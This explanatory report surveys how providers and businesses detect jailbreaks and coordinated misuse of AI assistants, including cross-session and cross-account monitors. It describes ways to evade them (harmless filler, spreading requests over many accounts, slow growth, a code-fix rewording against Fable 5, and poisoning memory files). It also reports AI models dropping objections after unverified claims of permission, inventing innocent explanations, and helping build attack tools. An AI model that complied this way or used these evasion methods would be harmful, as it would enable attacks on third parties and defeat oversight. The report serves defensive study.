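Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried to detect the split questions one at a time with Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. Its AUROC was 0.60 for split questions and 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks (0.5 is no better than chance). After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.76 for split questions and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

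They then gave the monitor a memory of each user's past messages. A window of the most recent messages worked when about half of them were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out of the window by sending harmless filler. A better design kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious messages, however old, and had a language model read them together. This raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one. Filler still caused many more false alarms in both cases.

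Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, works more like checking the reader's answers against the crossword grid. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model marks which of them the assistant has supplied, and the system combines the marks:

inventory = session 1 OR session 2 OR session 3 …

Suppose an attack has four components. If a user's first session supplies only the first component (1000), the second supplies nothing (0000) and the third supplies the third component (0010), the inventory is 1010, or two of the four components. The system flags the user once the inventory contains a set share of the components of any attack on the list. A component stays in the inventory after later harmless sessions and counts only once, even if the user repeats the request.

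On 336 test cases, judging each session alone caught 44.6% of attacks. Keeping the 20 most suspicious messages in memory caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a memory, and Magnet's additional three percentage points could be due to chance.

All three methods had a precision of about 95%, but attacks made up about half of the test cases. We calculate that Magnet wrongly flagged roughly 4% of harmless users. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about 2% of its flags would be right. Magnet also recognises only attacks that experts have already broken down, and it follows a single user ID.

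Keeping more messages in memory doesn't always help a model detect attacks. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, released a public test that includes customer-support scenarios. A model that read every message in order lost about half of its recall (the share of attacks caught) when attacks were visible only across sessions, even though the whole log fitted easily into its context window. A memory limited to 50 selected messages lost less recall. The test is small and synthetic, with 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and only Claude models judged them.

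### Adding up weak evidence

Another approach is to keep a running total of suspicion and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. The standard method, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), dates from the 1950s:

new total = max(0, old total + score − baseline)

The baseline is the average score of harmless messages. Suppose it is 2 and the limit is 5:

| Message | Attacker's score | Attacker's total | Harmless user's score | Harmless user's total |
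|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 (alarm) | 1 | 1 |

No message from the attacker scores 5, so a classifier that applied the same limit to each message would miss the attack. The harmless user also has one message that scores 4, but that user's total soon falls. A limit of 3 would have caught the attacker two messages earlier but caused more false alarms. The total can't go below zero, so a long polite opening doesn't offset the scores of later messages. Harmless filler in the middle of an attack does lower the total, whereas in Magnet it can't erase a mark.

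Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, applied CUSUM to gradual jailbreaks within one conversation. Their system reads the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at each turn and converts it into a risk score. When the total is close to the limit, the system also forecasts the next three turns twice, once as if the user were an attacker and once as if the user were harmless. A large gap between the forecasts triggers an early alarm. On the main test set, the researchers also tried the system without each part:

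| Version | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Average warning before the model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without forecasts | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |

CUSUM thus detected somewhat fewer attacks, and detected them somewhat later, but raised far fewer false alarms. Across all three test sets, the full system gave 1.06 to 1.20 turns of warning, with false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately, some from 2025, on average raised the alarm only after the model had complied.

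One turn is enough time to refuse, but the 7.9% false positive rate is too high for most customer service. The big retailer would get about 79,000 false alerts from its 999,000 harmless conversations a week. The retailer's actual rate could be quite different, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless test conversations to match the subjects of the attacks, which most shoppers never discuss.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

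An attacker with several accounts can defeat a monitor that tracks each user separately. In 2026 Brown and a largely different team built a monitor that ignores account boundaries. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

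In their test attack, one model divided difficult hacking exercises among other models, each of which saw only a fragment. The researchers hid these fragments in harmless records of coding and web-browsing assistants:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
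| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped modestly. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even if others had already succeeded. The retailer has 999 harmless conversations for every attempt, so its attacks would be about ten times more diluted than in the harder test.

Six people then attacked the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs and with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, detection stopped improving after the early turns. During the exercise, ambiguous messages could stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms, a problem the team addressed in the final design.

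Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted artificial campaigns in real chats from WildChat. The campaigns aimed to copy a model's abilities and did not use jailbreaks, but the detection problem is similar. A monitor can find a campaign only if it stands out from the groups that ordinary customers form, and a hundred students with the same homework can look more coordinated than a careful campaign.

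On 17 weeks of chats that Khilar had set aside for a final test, the detectors found simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the 50 planted accounts also sent ordinary messages, the best detector still found them in 50% to 96% of weeks. However, the planted accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts under observation. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5% or lower, and 40 attackers among 100,000 customers would make up only 0.04%.

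Khilar's monitor also can't identify a group's intent. In an earlier round, harmless teams running a public maths test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about four weeks out of five. In real campaigns, almost all the accounts it flagged were members, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the membership. Another method, given 30% of a campaign's accounts, recovered at least 96% of the membership, although Khilar set its threshold already knowing which accounts were members. Investigators could get a starting set of accounts from a shared payment card, then use similar requests to help find the rest.

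A monitor that learns what is normal from recent weeks can also miss a campaign that grows slowly, because the campaign becomes part of the baseline. Slow growth cut the best detector's success rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar advises providers to keep frozen copies of older baselines for comparison.

### Updating a classifier from a few caught examples

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that automated attacks on classifiers can succeed but produce many flagged attempts, which is a reason to monitor across requests. The flagged attempts can also help improve the classifier.

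Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a defender could block six kinds of jailbreak after seeing one successful example of each. They used three models that are now old. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, and the team retrained an input classifier on the imitations and some harmless chats. Attack success fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for modified versions. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

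When the imitations were left out of retraining, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Simple text-matching rules also stopped most repeats but worked less well on modified versions. A pool shop could use such a rule to block a pasted script on the first evening, while it waits for a better defence from its provider.

Someone still has to notice the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review would find it. They also warn that a quick repair is of limited use if a single answer can cause serious harm.

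In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the detection of new attacks. They worked with a toll-road operator whose customer assistant might, for example, be asked how to avoid paying. Their classifier detects messages unlike its training data and updates itself on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two update steps, but the slowest case took 38.

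*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in commercial use at the security company Sangfor. The system groups unfamiliar messages and sends a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. If staff confirm a new kind of harm, the system writes training examples and retrains the classifier. For new jailbreak techniques, staff collect the 30 or more examples themselves. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90, and includes about two hours of human work. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over, as judged by Sangfor's own standard for release.

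These results give businesses a reason to group alerts by technique, even when they can't tell who sent the messages. The retailer's 950 true alerts a week might involve only a dozen techniques. If staff group the alerts this way and send the provider a few examples of each technique, one update could stop hundreds of people who copied the same post. To find a campaign, staff would still need the signals that link accounts.

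Rapid response is much less useful against split tasks. A pasted jailbreak script is a good training example for a classifier, but training it to block one part of a split task, such as a question about a French river, would mostly block people who ask for ordinary reasons.

### No public test with real multi-account traffic

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, knows of no public dataset of language model use with labelled attacks. Providers have good reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how many attacks got through, create legal risks and show attackers which behaviour the detectors look for.

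Researchers therefore plant artificial attacks in whatever traffic they can obtain. Khilar treated each scrambled IP address as an account, which merges people who share a connection. Brown and colleagues used records of coding and web-browsing assistants, which have little in common with a bank's customer service. Neither test included payment details, so neither could measure how much the stronger linking signals would add.

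Lee's alternative is a simulator that generates user sessions, including campaigns across several accounts. A detector trained on these sessions scored 0.993 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall against the true labels, but only 0.313 against the late and incomplete labels that a real safety team would have. A provider might therefore underrate a good detector when testing it on its own logs. Lee's detector also classifies each session separately, and Lee leaves the detection of whole campaigns to later work.

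None of these experiments tested whether a monitor can distinguish a campaign from 300 strangers who copied the same script. Providers could help by reporting how strongly their ordinary users cluster, without publishing conversations. Khilar has released software that measures this. On one of its measures, clustering roughly doubled between two periods of the same public chat collection, so providers would need to repeat the measurement regularly.

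## What records of real use show

No public dataset contains labelled attacks on business assistants, but researchers have studied jailbreaks that people posted on forums, typed into public chatbots or left on their own computers. Anthropic has also published some findings from its own traffic.

### Prompts shared on forums

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an early large collection of 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites, covering December 2022 to December 2023. The team counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels.

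Shen and colleagues then sorted the jailbreaks by wording. They linked two prompts if few enough character changes would turn one into the other, then used software to divide the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", but the members are similar texts, not people who know each other. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups averaged two accounts and lasted an average of 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Prompts in the most widespread group told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules to follow.

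Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The busiest account posted 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers, adapting them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. It looks like a few dedicated people write jailbreaks and many others pass on what they find, which is how copied techniques spread. The data don't measure how often anyone used a prompt, and someone who spends eight months on jailbreaks may still be working alone.

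Some people also tried to keep their methods private. One group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit from Discord, apparently because members had asked each other not to post them in public, where they might be detected. So if a retailer can't find a script online, the accounts using it aren't necessarily organised, as they may all belong to members of the same private chat server.

### Tactics in public chat logs

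For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers took single-message conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of real users' chats, and selected those that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They then tried each prompt on a small model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that got a harmful answer.

GPT-4 listed the tactics in each prompt, starting from 35 that the researchers had identified by hand. It found 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt, and software merged similar ones to leave 5,688. Many were stylistic, such as treating the subject as a joke or putting a content warning before it.

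The figure of 5,688 depends heavily on how finely GPT-4 divided the tactics and on how many prompts it read. When the researchers applied the same method to 666 DAN-style templates, they got 510 distinct tactics, which is more per prompt because larger samples contain more repeats. The variety still matters for linking accounts. If most jailbreaks combine several common tactics, two strangers will often share one. Sharing an unusual combination of six tactics is better evidence of a common source, although that source may be a public post.

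The chat logs don't represent ordinary customers either. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers compared the collections with their own traffic and found that LMSYS-1M contained more conversations in which people deliberately tested a model's limits.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, used a much larger sample of 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, two of them from DEF CON, a hacker conference. On measures such as vocabulary and predictability, jailbreaks were barely more complex than normal conversations, with negligible differences in 33 of 36 comparisons.

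Creo and colleagues defined a successful jailbreak as a conversation in which software rated both the user's text and the model's answer as toxic. An exchange of insults would count, but a polite request for malware from someone pretending to be a security tester probably wouldn't. The result is therefore better evidence about offensive conversations than about jailbreaks, and the 5% of conversations they classed as successful or failed attempts is not a usable base rate.

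*SoK* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, a public database of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. The prompts come from datasets released with research on attacks and defences, so the total mostly reflects how many prompts researchers have collected or generated.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex save a log of prompts on the user's computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published *Keep going bro you've got this*, an analysis of hackers' logs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online.

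Talos found that most of the time people claimed to have permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. They said they owned the system, or that the work was for a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers practise on systems set up for the purpose. Others split a task across sessions, and one wrote a claim of authorisation into the assistant's long-term memory so that it applied to every later conversation.

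One operator was building a system to email millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with the company, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed, without proof, that the addresses belonged to the company's own former users, the model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

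Models sometimes refused, but not consistently. In one set of 64 sessions, the model declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, yet in other sessions it helped with password attacks after the operator briefly claimed ownership. Another operator, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to resist only after it had supplied a basic version.

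Jailbreaks from laboratories look very different. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 from bug bounties, government testers and academic papers, and 19 of them used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. The difference in targets probably explains much of this. Many laboratory attackers try to get past classifiers that guard against questions about weapons, where a good excuse doesn't help much. The people in Talos's logs mostly wanted code and network scans, which professionals request every day. They didn't need a cipher when a one-line lie worked, so we can't tell from the logs whether a cipher would have worked too.

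Talos doesn't say how many people or prompts it studied, so nobody can turn "most of the time" into a success rate. Some of the claims of permission may have been true. One workspace listed the systems that a private bug bounty allowed its participants to test, and Talos concluded that its owner was probably a legitimate researcher, which would mean there was no jailbreak in that case.

Other evidence suggests that safeguards work better than Talos's account implies. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a database of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground and found little sign that AI had lowered the skill needed for cybercrime. They also found some encouraging evidence that safeguards were limiting its use. They thought the role of jailbroken models as hacking tutors was overstated, because newcomers value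 the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

Both accounts could be right. Talos looked only at people who were already using AI for their projects, while a forum also includes those who tried it and gave up. The forum study came out in March 2026, however, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

### The same excuse from separate operators

In June 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported that several attackers seemed to have told their AI assistants the same cover story. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks on AI software and other online services in which the attacking programs carried labels presenting them as part of a capture-the-flag contest or a search for known flaws. The labels appeared in the name a program sends when it contacts a website, and also in passwords and cloud session names, where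 they served no purpose.

According to Clark, the attackers asked a coding assistant for an exploit and said it was for a contest, and the assistant copied this wording into the code. This explanation is plausible, but Sysdig saw only the attacks, not the prompts.

The labels came from ten network addresses. Two operators that Sysdig tracks separately used exactly the same label against the same target. Clark says they may have been working together, had the same ready-made tool, or independently given an AI model the same excuse. Clark favours the last explanation.

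That conclusion seems too confident for these two operators, because later data showed them using identical labels against three other programs as well. Two people who make similar requests to similar models might get the same odd label once, but several matches more likely reflect a shared tool or a direct connection. The case for independence is stronger for the wider group, since most of the other addresses used different labels and attacked a variety of targets.

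In Talos's logs, people working in different languages on unrelated projects also described their work as a contest or a bug bounty. The excuse is easy to think of and often works, so unconnected people will keep coming up with it. If ten of a retailer's customers claim to be taking part in a security contest, that is almost no evidence that they know each other. If they all send the same unusual string of text, that deserves more attention, but staff still have to rule out a shared tool.

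The contest labels also misled AI models that Sysdig used to analyse the attacks, and the models classified the traffic as harmless. A business that uses a model for triage should tell it not to treat such labels as proof of permission.

### Grouping conversations by meaning

A provider can look for patterns across its traffic without having staff read every conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar ones. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for the group. Analysts can browse thousands of these groups, arranged under broader headings. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system recovered the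 correct categories with 94% accuracy.

For general research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations and removes any summary that contains private information. Anthropic turns off both protections for safety investigations and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts. The minimum group size would otherwise hide a campaign run from a handful of accounts.

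Clio revealed one network in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and banned them.

In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play. A script copied from a forum would produce the same pattern. Anthropic says further investigation showed that the accounts were coordinated, but it doesn't describe the evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether it ruled out copying. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's groups only as leads, and Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts because of them.

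The same groups can reveal mistakes by safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where the rating and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged help with job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

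Clio is much less useful for isolated attempts, because one extreme conversation doesn't form a group. It also can't establish what people intend, or prove that a type of abuse is absent.

A large business could build something similar for its own assistant. Clio cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, so at that price the big retailer would pay roughly $490 a week for its million weekly conversations. The main expense would be the staff who investigate the results.

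Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions used Insights for their own studies. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic left out all data from its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the samples contain no conversations from assistants that businesses run through its API.

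The models that write the summaries in this kind of system can be manipulated. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations with hidden instructions in a local copy of Clio. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could get the summaries to reveal that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The medical conversations were artificial. Outside testers who audited the pilot's privacy protections for Anthropic could not identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations. People running a campaign might be able to use the same trick to make the summary of their own activity look harmless.

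### What the ban figures count

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) gives Anthropic's most detailed figures on banned accounts. It covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

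These are percentages of the 832 accounts, not of everyone Anthropic banned for cyber abuse. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques, and they don't say how many they left out. This selection probably favours people who did a lot with Claude or whom Anthropic investigated closely. The median account of the 832 used 16 different techniques, and a typical banned account may well have used fewer.

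Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score measures how worrying the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded, so an account can score well above zero without any known victim.

Total bans are much higher. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The total includes bans for using Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and one operator who registers accounts automatically can add thousands of bans, so the increase does not mean that there were eight times as many attackers.

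Neither publication reports how many of the banned users had jailbroken the model. A user can get banned after a series of refusals, or for misusing answers that there was no reason to withhold.

### What got posted, exposed or caught

| Record | How a jailbreak gets into it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forum collections | Somebody posts it | People who keep their methods private |
| Public chat logs | Somebody types it into a chatbot whose logs are published | People who avoid such chatbots |
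| Attackers' own logs | Somebody leaves the files exposed | Careful attackers |
| Summaries of traffic | It resembles other conversations | People who make isolated attempts |
| Ban figures | The provider notices the account | People who escape detection |

These gaps affect what a typical jailbreak seems to look like. People post long role-play scripts on forums because others can reuse them, but nobody needs a forum post to learn how to claim ownership of a server. Attackers may have switched to simpler methods between the scripts of 2023 and Talos's logs from 2026, but the contrast is weak evidence of a switch, because forum users and careless hackers would probably have looked different in any year.

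Ban figures have a similar problem because they partly reflect what the provider is looking for. If Anthropic improves its detection of one kind of attack, bans for that kind will rise even if the number of attackers stays the same.

Some people never appear in a provider's records because they use models with no safeguards to bypass. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned a total of 61 uncensored models. One operator in Talos's logs switched to such a model after an ordinary one refused to look for weaknesses in an app. The ordinary model's provider would have seen only a failed attempt, although the operator went on to break into at least one app and copy the records of more than 1,300 users.

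For a pool shop or a retailer, the largest gap in these records is their coverage of businesses' own assistants. The forum prompts mostly targeted ChatGPT, Talos's logs came largely from coding tools, and Clio's published results cover only consumer accounts. None of these records shows what share of the jailbreak attempts against a shop's assistant are isolated, copied or coordinated.

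## Case reports of lone attackers and publicly announced jailbreaks

Two of the best-known cases involving businesses' own assistants are old and rather silly. In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website. Chris White, a software engineer, got it to write a program for simulating fluids. Another visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with everything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar, and the assistant accepted.

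Bakke had a screenshot but did not get a car. The dealer drew a lot of mockery, and the assistant soon disappeared from its site. Bakke's post reached millions of people, and some of them tried the same assistant, or those of other dealers, to see what else they could make it do.

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was using the delivery firm DPD's AI assistant to try to trace a missing parcel. The assistant couldn't find the parcel or put him through to a person, so he started asking it for other things. It swore, wrote a poem about how useless it was, and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Hundreds of thousands of people saw his screenshots within a day. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of its chat service.

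Before Bakke's post, the dealer's logs would have contained a few strange conversations, which an employee could reasonably have treated as isolated attempts. Soon after the post, strangers tried variations on the same joke. By then, suspending Bakke would have achieved nothing, but a rule that kept the assistant from agreeing to prices would have stopped both his attempt and the copies.

Close matches from recent years are hard to find. In August 2025 the fast-food chain Taco Bell said it was rethinking its use of AI at drive-throughs after videos of the assistant's failures spread online, including one in which a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. That was closer to a prank than a jailbreak, since the assistant apparently had no rule against large orders. In 2026 Willison linked to an account of a public challenge in which 2,000 people tried to hack Fernando Irarrázaval's AI assistant.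 The participants shared a target and an aim because they were responding to the same invitation, and they didn't need to know one another.

Bakke's screenshot, though a single case, is enough to prove that a customer can talk an assistant into a ridiculous promise. After it, no supplier could honestly tell a car dealer that this would never happen. But the case doesn't show how many other people had tried and failed, or had succeeded without posting about it.

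### The Fable 5 dispute

The stakes were much higher in June 2026, when a disputed jailbreak led to the withdrawal of one of the most capable public models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| By June 11 | Pliny the Liberator claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
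| June 15 | Dozens of security experts publish an open letter against the controls |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release" and admitted they were stricter than it would have liked. Pliny announced a jailbreak almost immediately afterward. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to get useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

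Anthropic replied that Pliny had only gotten the model to continue after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its classifiers to get genuinely dangerous material. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Both accounts could be largely true. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a user could mistake Opus 4.8's answer for Fable 5's. Getting a model to carry on after a refusal also counts as a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the classifiers still work. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders can't check its claim about which model wrote what because only Anthropic has the full logs.

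Despite the denial, about two weeks after the launch Schneier (2026) repeated the claim as fact in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, published on a widely followed security blog.

0DIN, an AI security group that runs known attacks against new models, did a more systematic test. It found 11 working jailbreaks in Fable 5, compared with 91 in Opus 4.8 and 130 in Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the test short, so 11 is a minimum, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks. 0DIN also blames Pliny's post for the export controls, but Anthropic attributes them to the report by Amazon's researchers. Accounts from people who read that report or discussed it with the company support Anthropic's explanation.

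### What Amazon's researchers did

Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Moussouris describes its contents in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws planted in it, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and turned the output into scripts that test the patches through several manual steps. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the technique amounted to a three-word request.

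This jailbreak works because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anyone who compares the code before and after the fix can see much of what the model had refused to point out.

The government's order cited national security. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. Fable 5 has the same ability, and only its safeguards keep the public from using it. In one case the researchers' method also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official who learned three days after the launch that rewording a request could get past the safeguards had some reason to worry about what a hostile researcher might find.

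Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the report itself gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the same rewording might also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find, and testing that would require harder code.

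Anthropic's comparison is still worth copying for triage. If a pool shop's assistant gives a customer an alarming answer, staff can ask the provider whether weaker models give the same one. If they do, the answer itself is less urgent, but that doesn't excuse the failed safeguard.

### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Moussouris thinks the report described ordinary bug fixing. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and Moussouris argues that losing this ability would make a model worse at defence. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, Moussouris calls it "the model working as intended" and denies being paid by Anthropic.

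The new classifier suggests that Moussouris was right about the downsides of a fix but too pessimistic about whether one was possible. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

The open letter is less useful as evidence about the technique. Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and says colleagues signed without seeing it. Their signatures show how much they valued the model, but they couldn't judge how dangerous the bypass was.

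Some people doubted that security was the government's real concern. Senator Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls. In an Axios report that Willison quotes, a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might mainly be about Anthropic's attitude. The government's reaction is therefore a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was, though the technical worry may still have been sincere.

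### Nineteen days without the model

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need their own controls to check nationality.

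A pool shop whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model for 19 days because of a technique that none of its customers had used. The practical protection is to have a second model tested in advance. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, written on the day access returned. Anthropic had agreed to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

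Anthropic also began working with other companies on a scale for jailbreak severity, and opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find this channel unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, warn other affected providers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. However, the channel doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks. Someone who finds a different kind may still have to choose between reporting it to a programme that forbids publication and posting it on X, which is one reason people so often reveal jailbreaks by boasting about them.

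### A universal jailbreak in July

On July 9, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, after the White House approved a wider release. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the UK's AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in the model within hours. The newsletter describes this as the same pattern that forced Fable 5 offline.

The technique reported for Fable 5 was narrow, while the ones AISI found for GPT-5.6 Sol were universal. AISI is a government testing body, so its finding deserves more weight than a set of screenshots on X. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available, and in early August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still describing it as OpenAI's flagship. A business that judged jailbreaks by whether governments acted on them would have wrongly ranked the Fable 5 technique as the more serious of the two.

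### One operator with 73 keys

People who announce a jailbreak usually want credit for it. The operator known as bandcampro wanted money, and his methods became public only because he accidentally left his whole working environment exposed online. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes what the security company's researchers found there. (It dates the discovery to May 2026 but also mentions a first report to subscribers in February.)

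Since February 2021 this Russian speaker had run a Telegram channel for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, posing as a patriotic American. It had about 17,000 subscribers, whom he called "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to fool. He planned to make money from them by driving up the price of a cryptocurrency and then selling it.

From September 2025 he handed more and more of the work to AI, mainly Google's Gemini. He told Gemini that he was an authorised security tester, and it saved the claim in a memory file. Later he got it to save an instruction to stop refusing or questioning his requests. Gemini's command-line tool loads that file at the start of every session, so he didn't have to repeat the jailbreak. A monitor that read only his new messages would have missed the saved text that made Gemini comply. Any business whose assistant remembers its users should therefore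 check what the assistant has stored about them.

Trend Micro calls the result an "abliterated" Gemini, but bandcampro had no access to the model's internals. Deleting the saved instructions would probably have restored many of the refusals.

In one working session of about 16 hours, Gemini moved the server Bandcampro used to control other machines, fixed its faults, set up email tools, and built a system that rewrote news stories as posts for the channel. Bandcampro then apparently slept for nine hours, and woke to find that the system had posted every 20 minutes all night, with Russian slang in some of the English posts. He had Gemini limit the posts to hours when an American would plausibly be awake.

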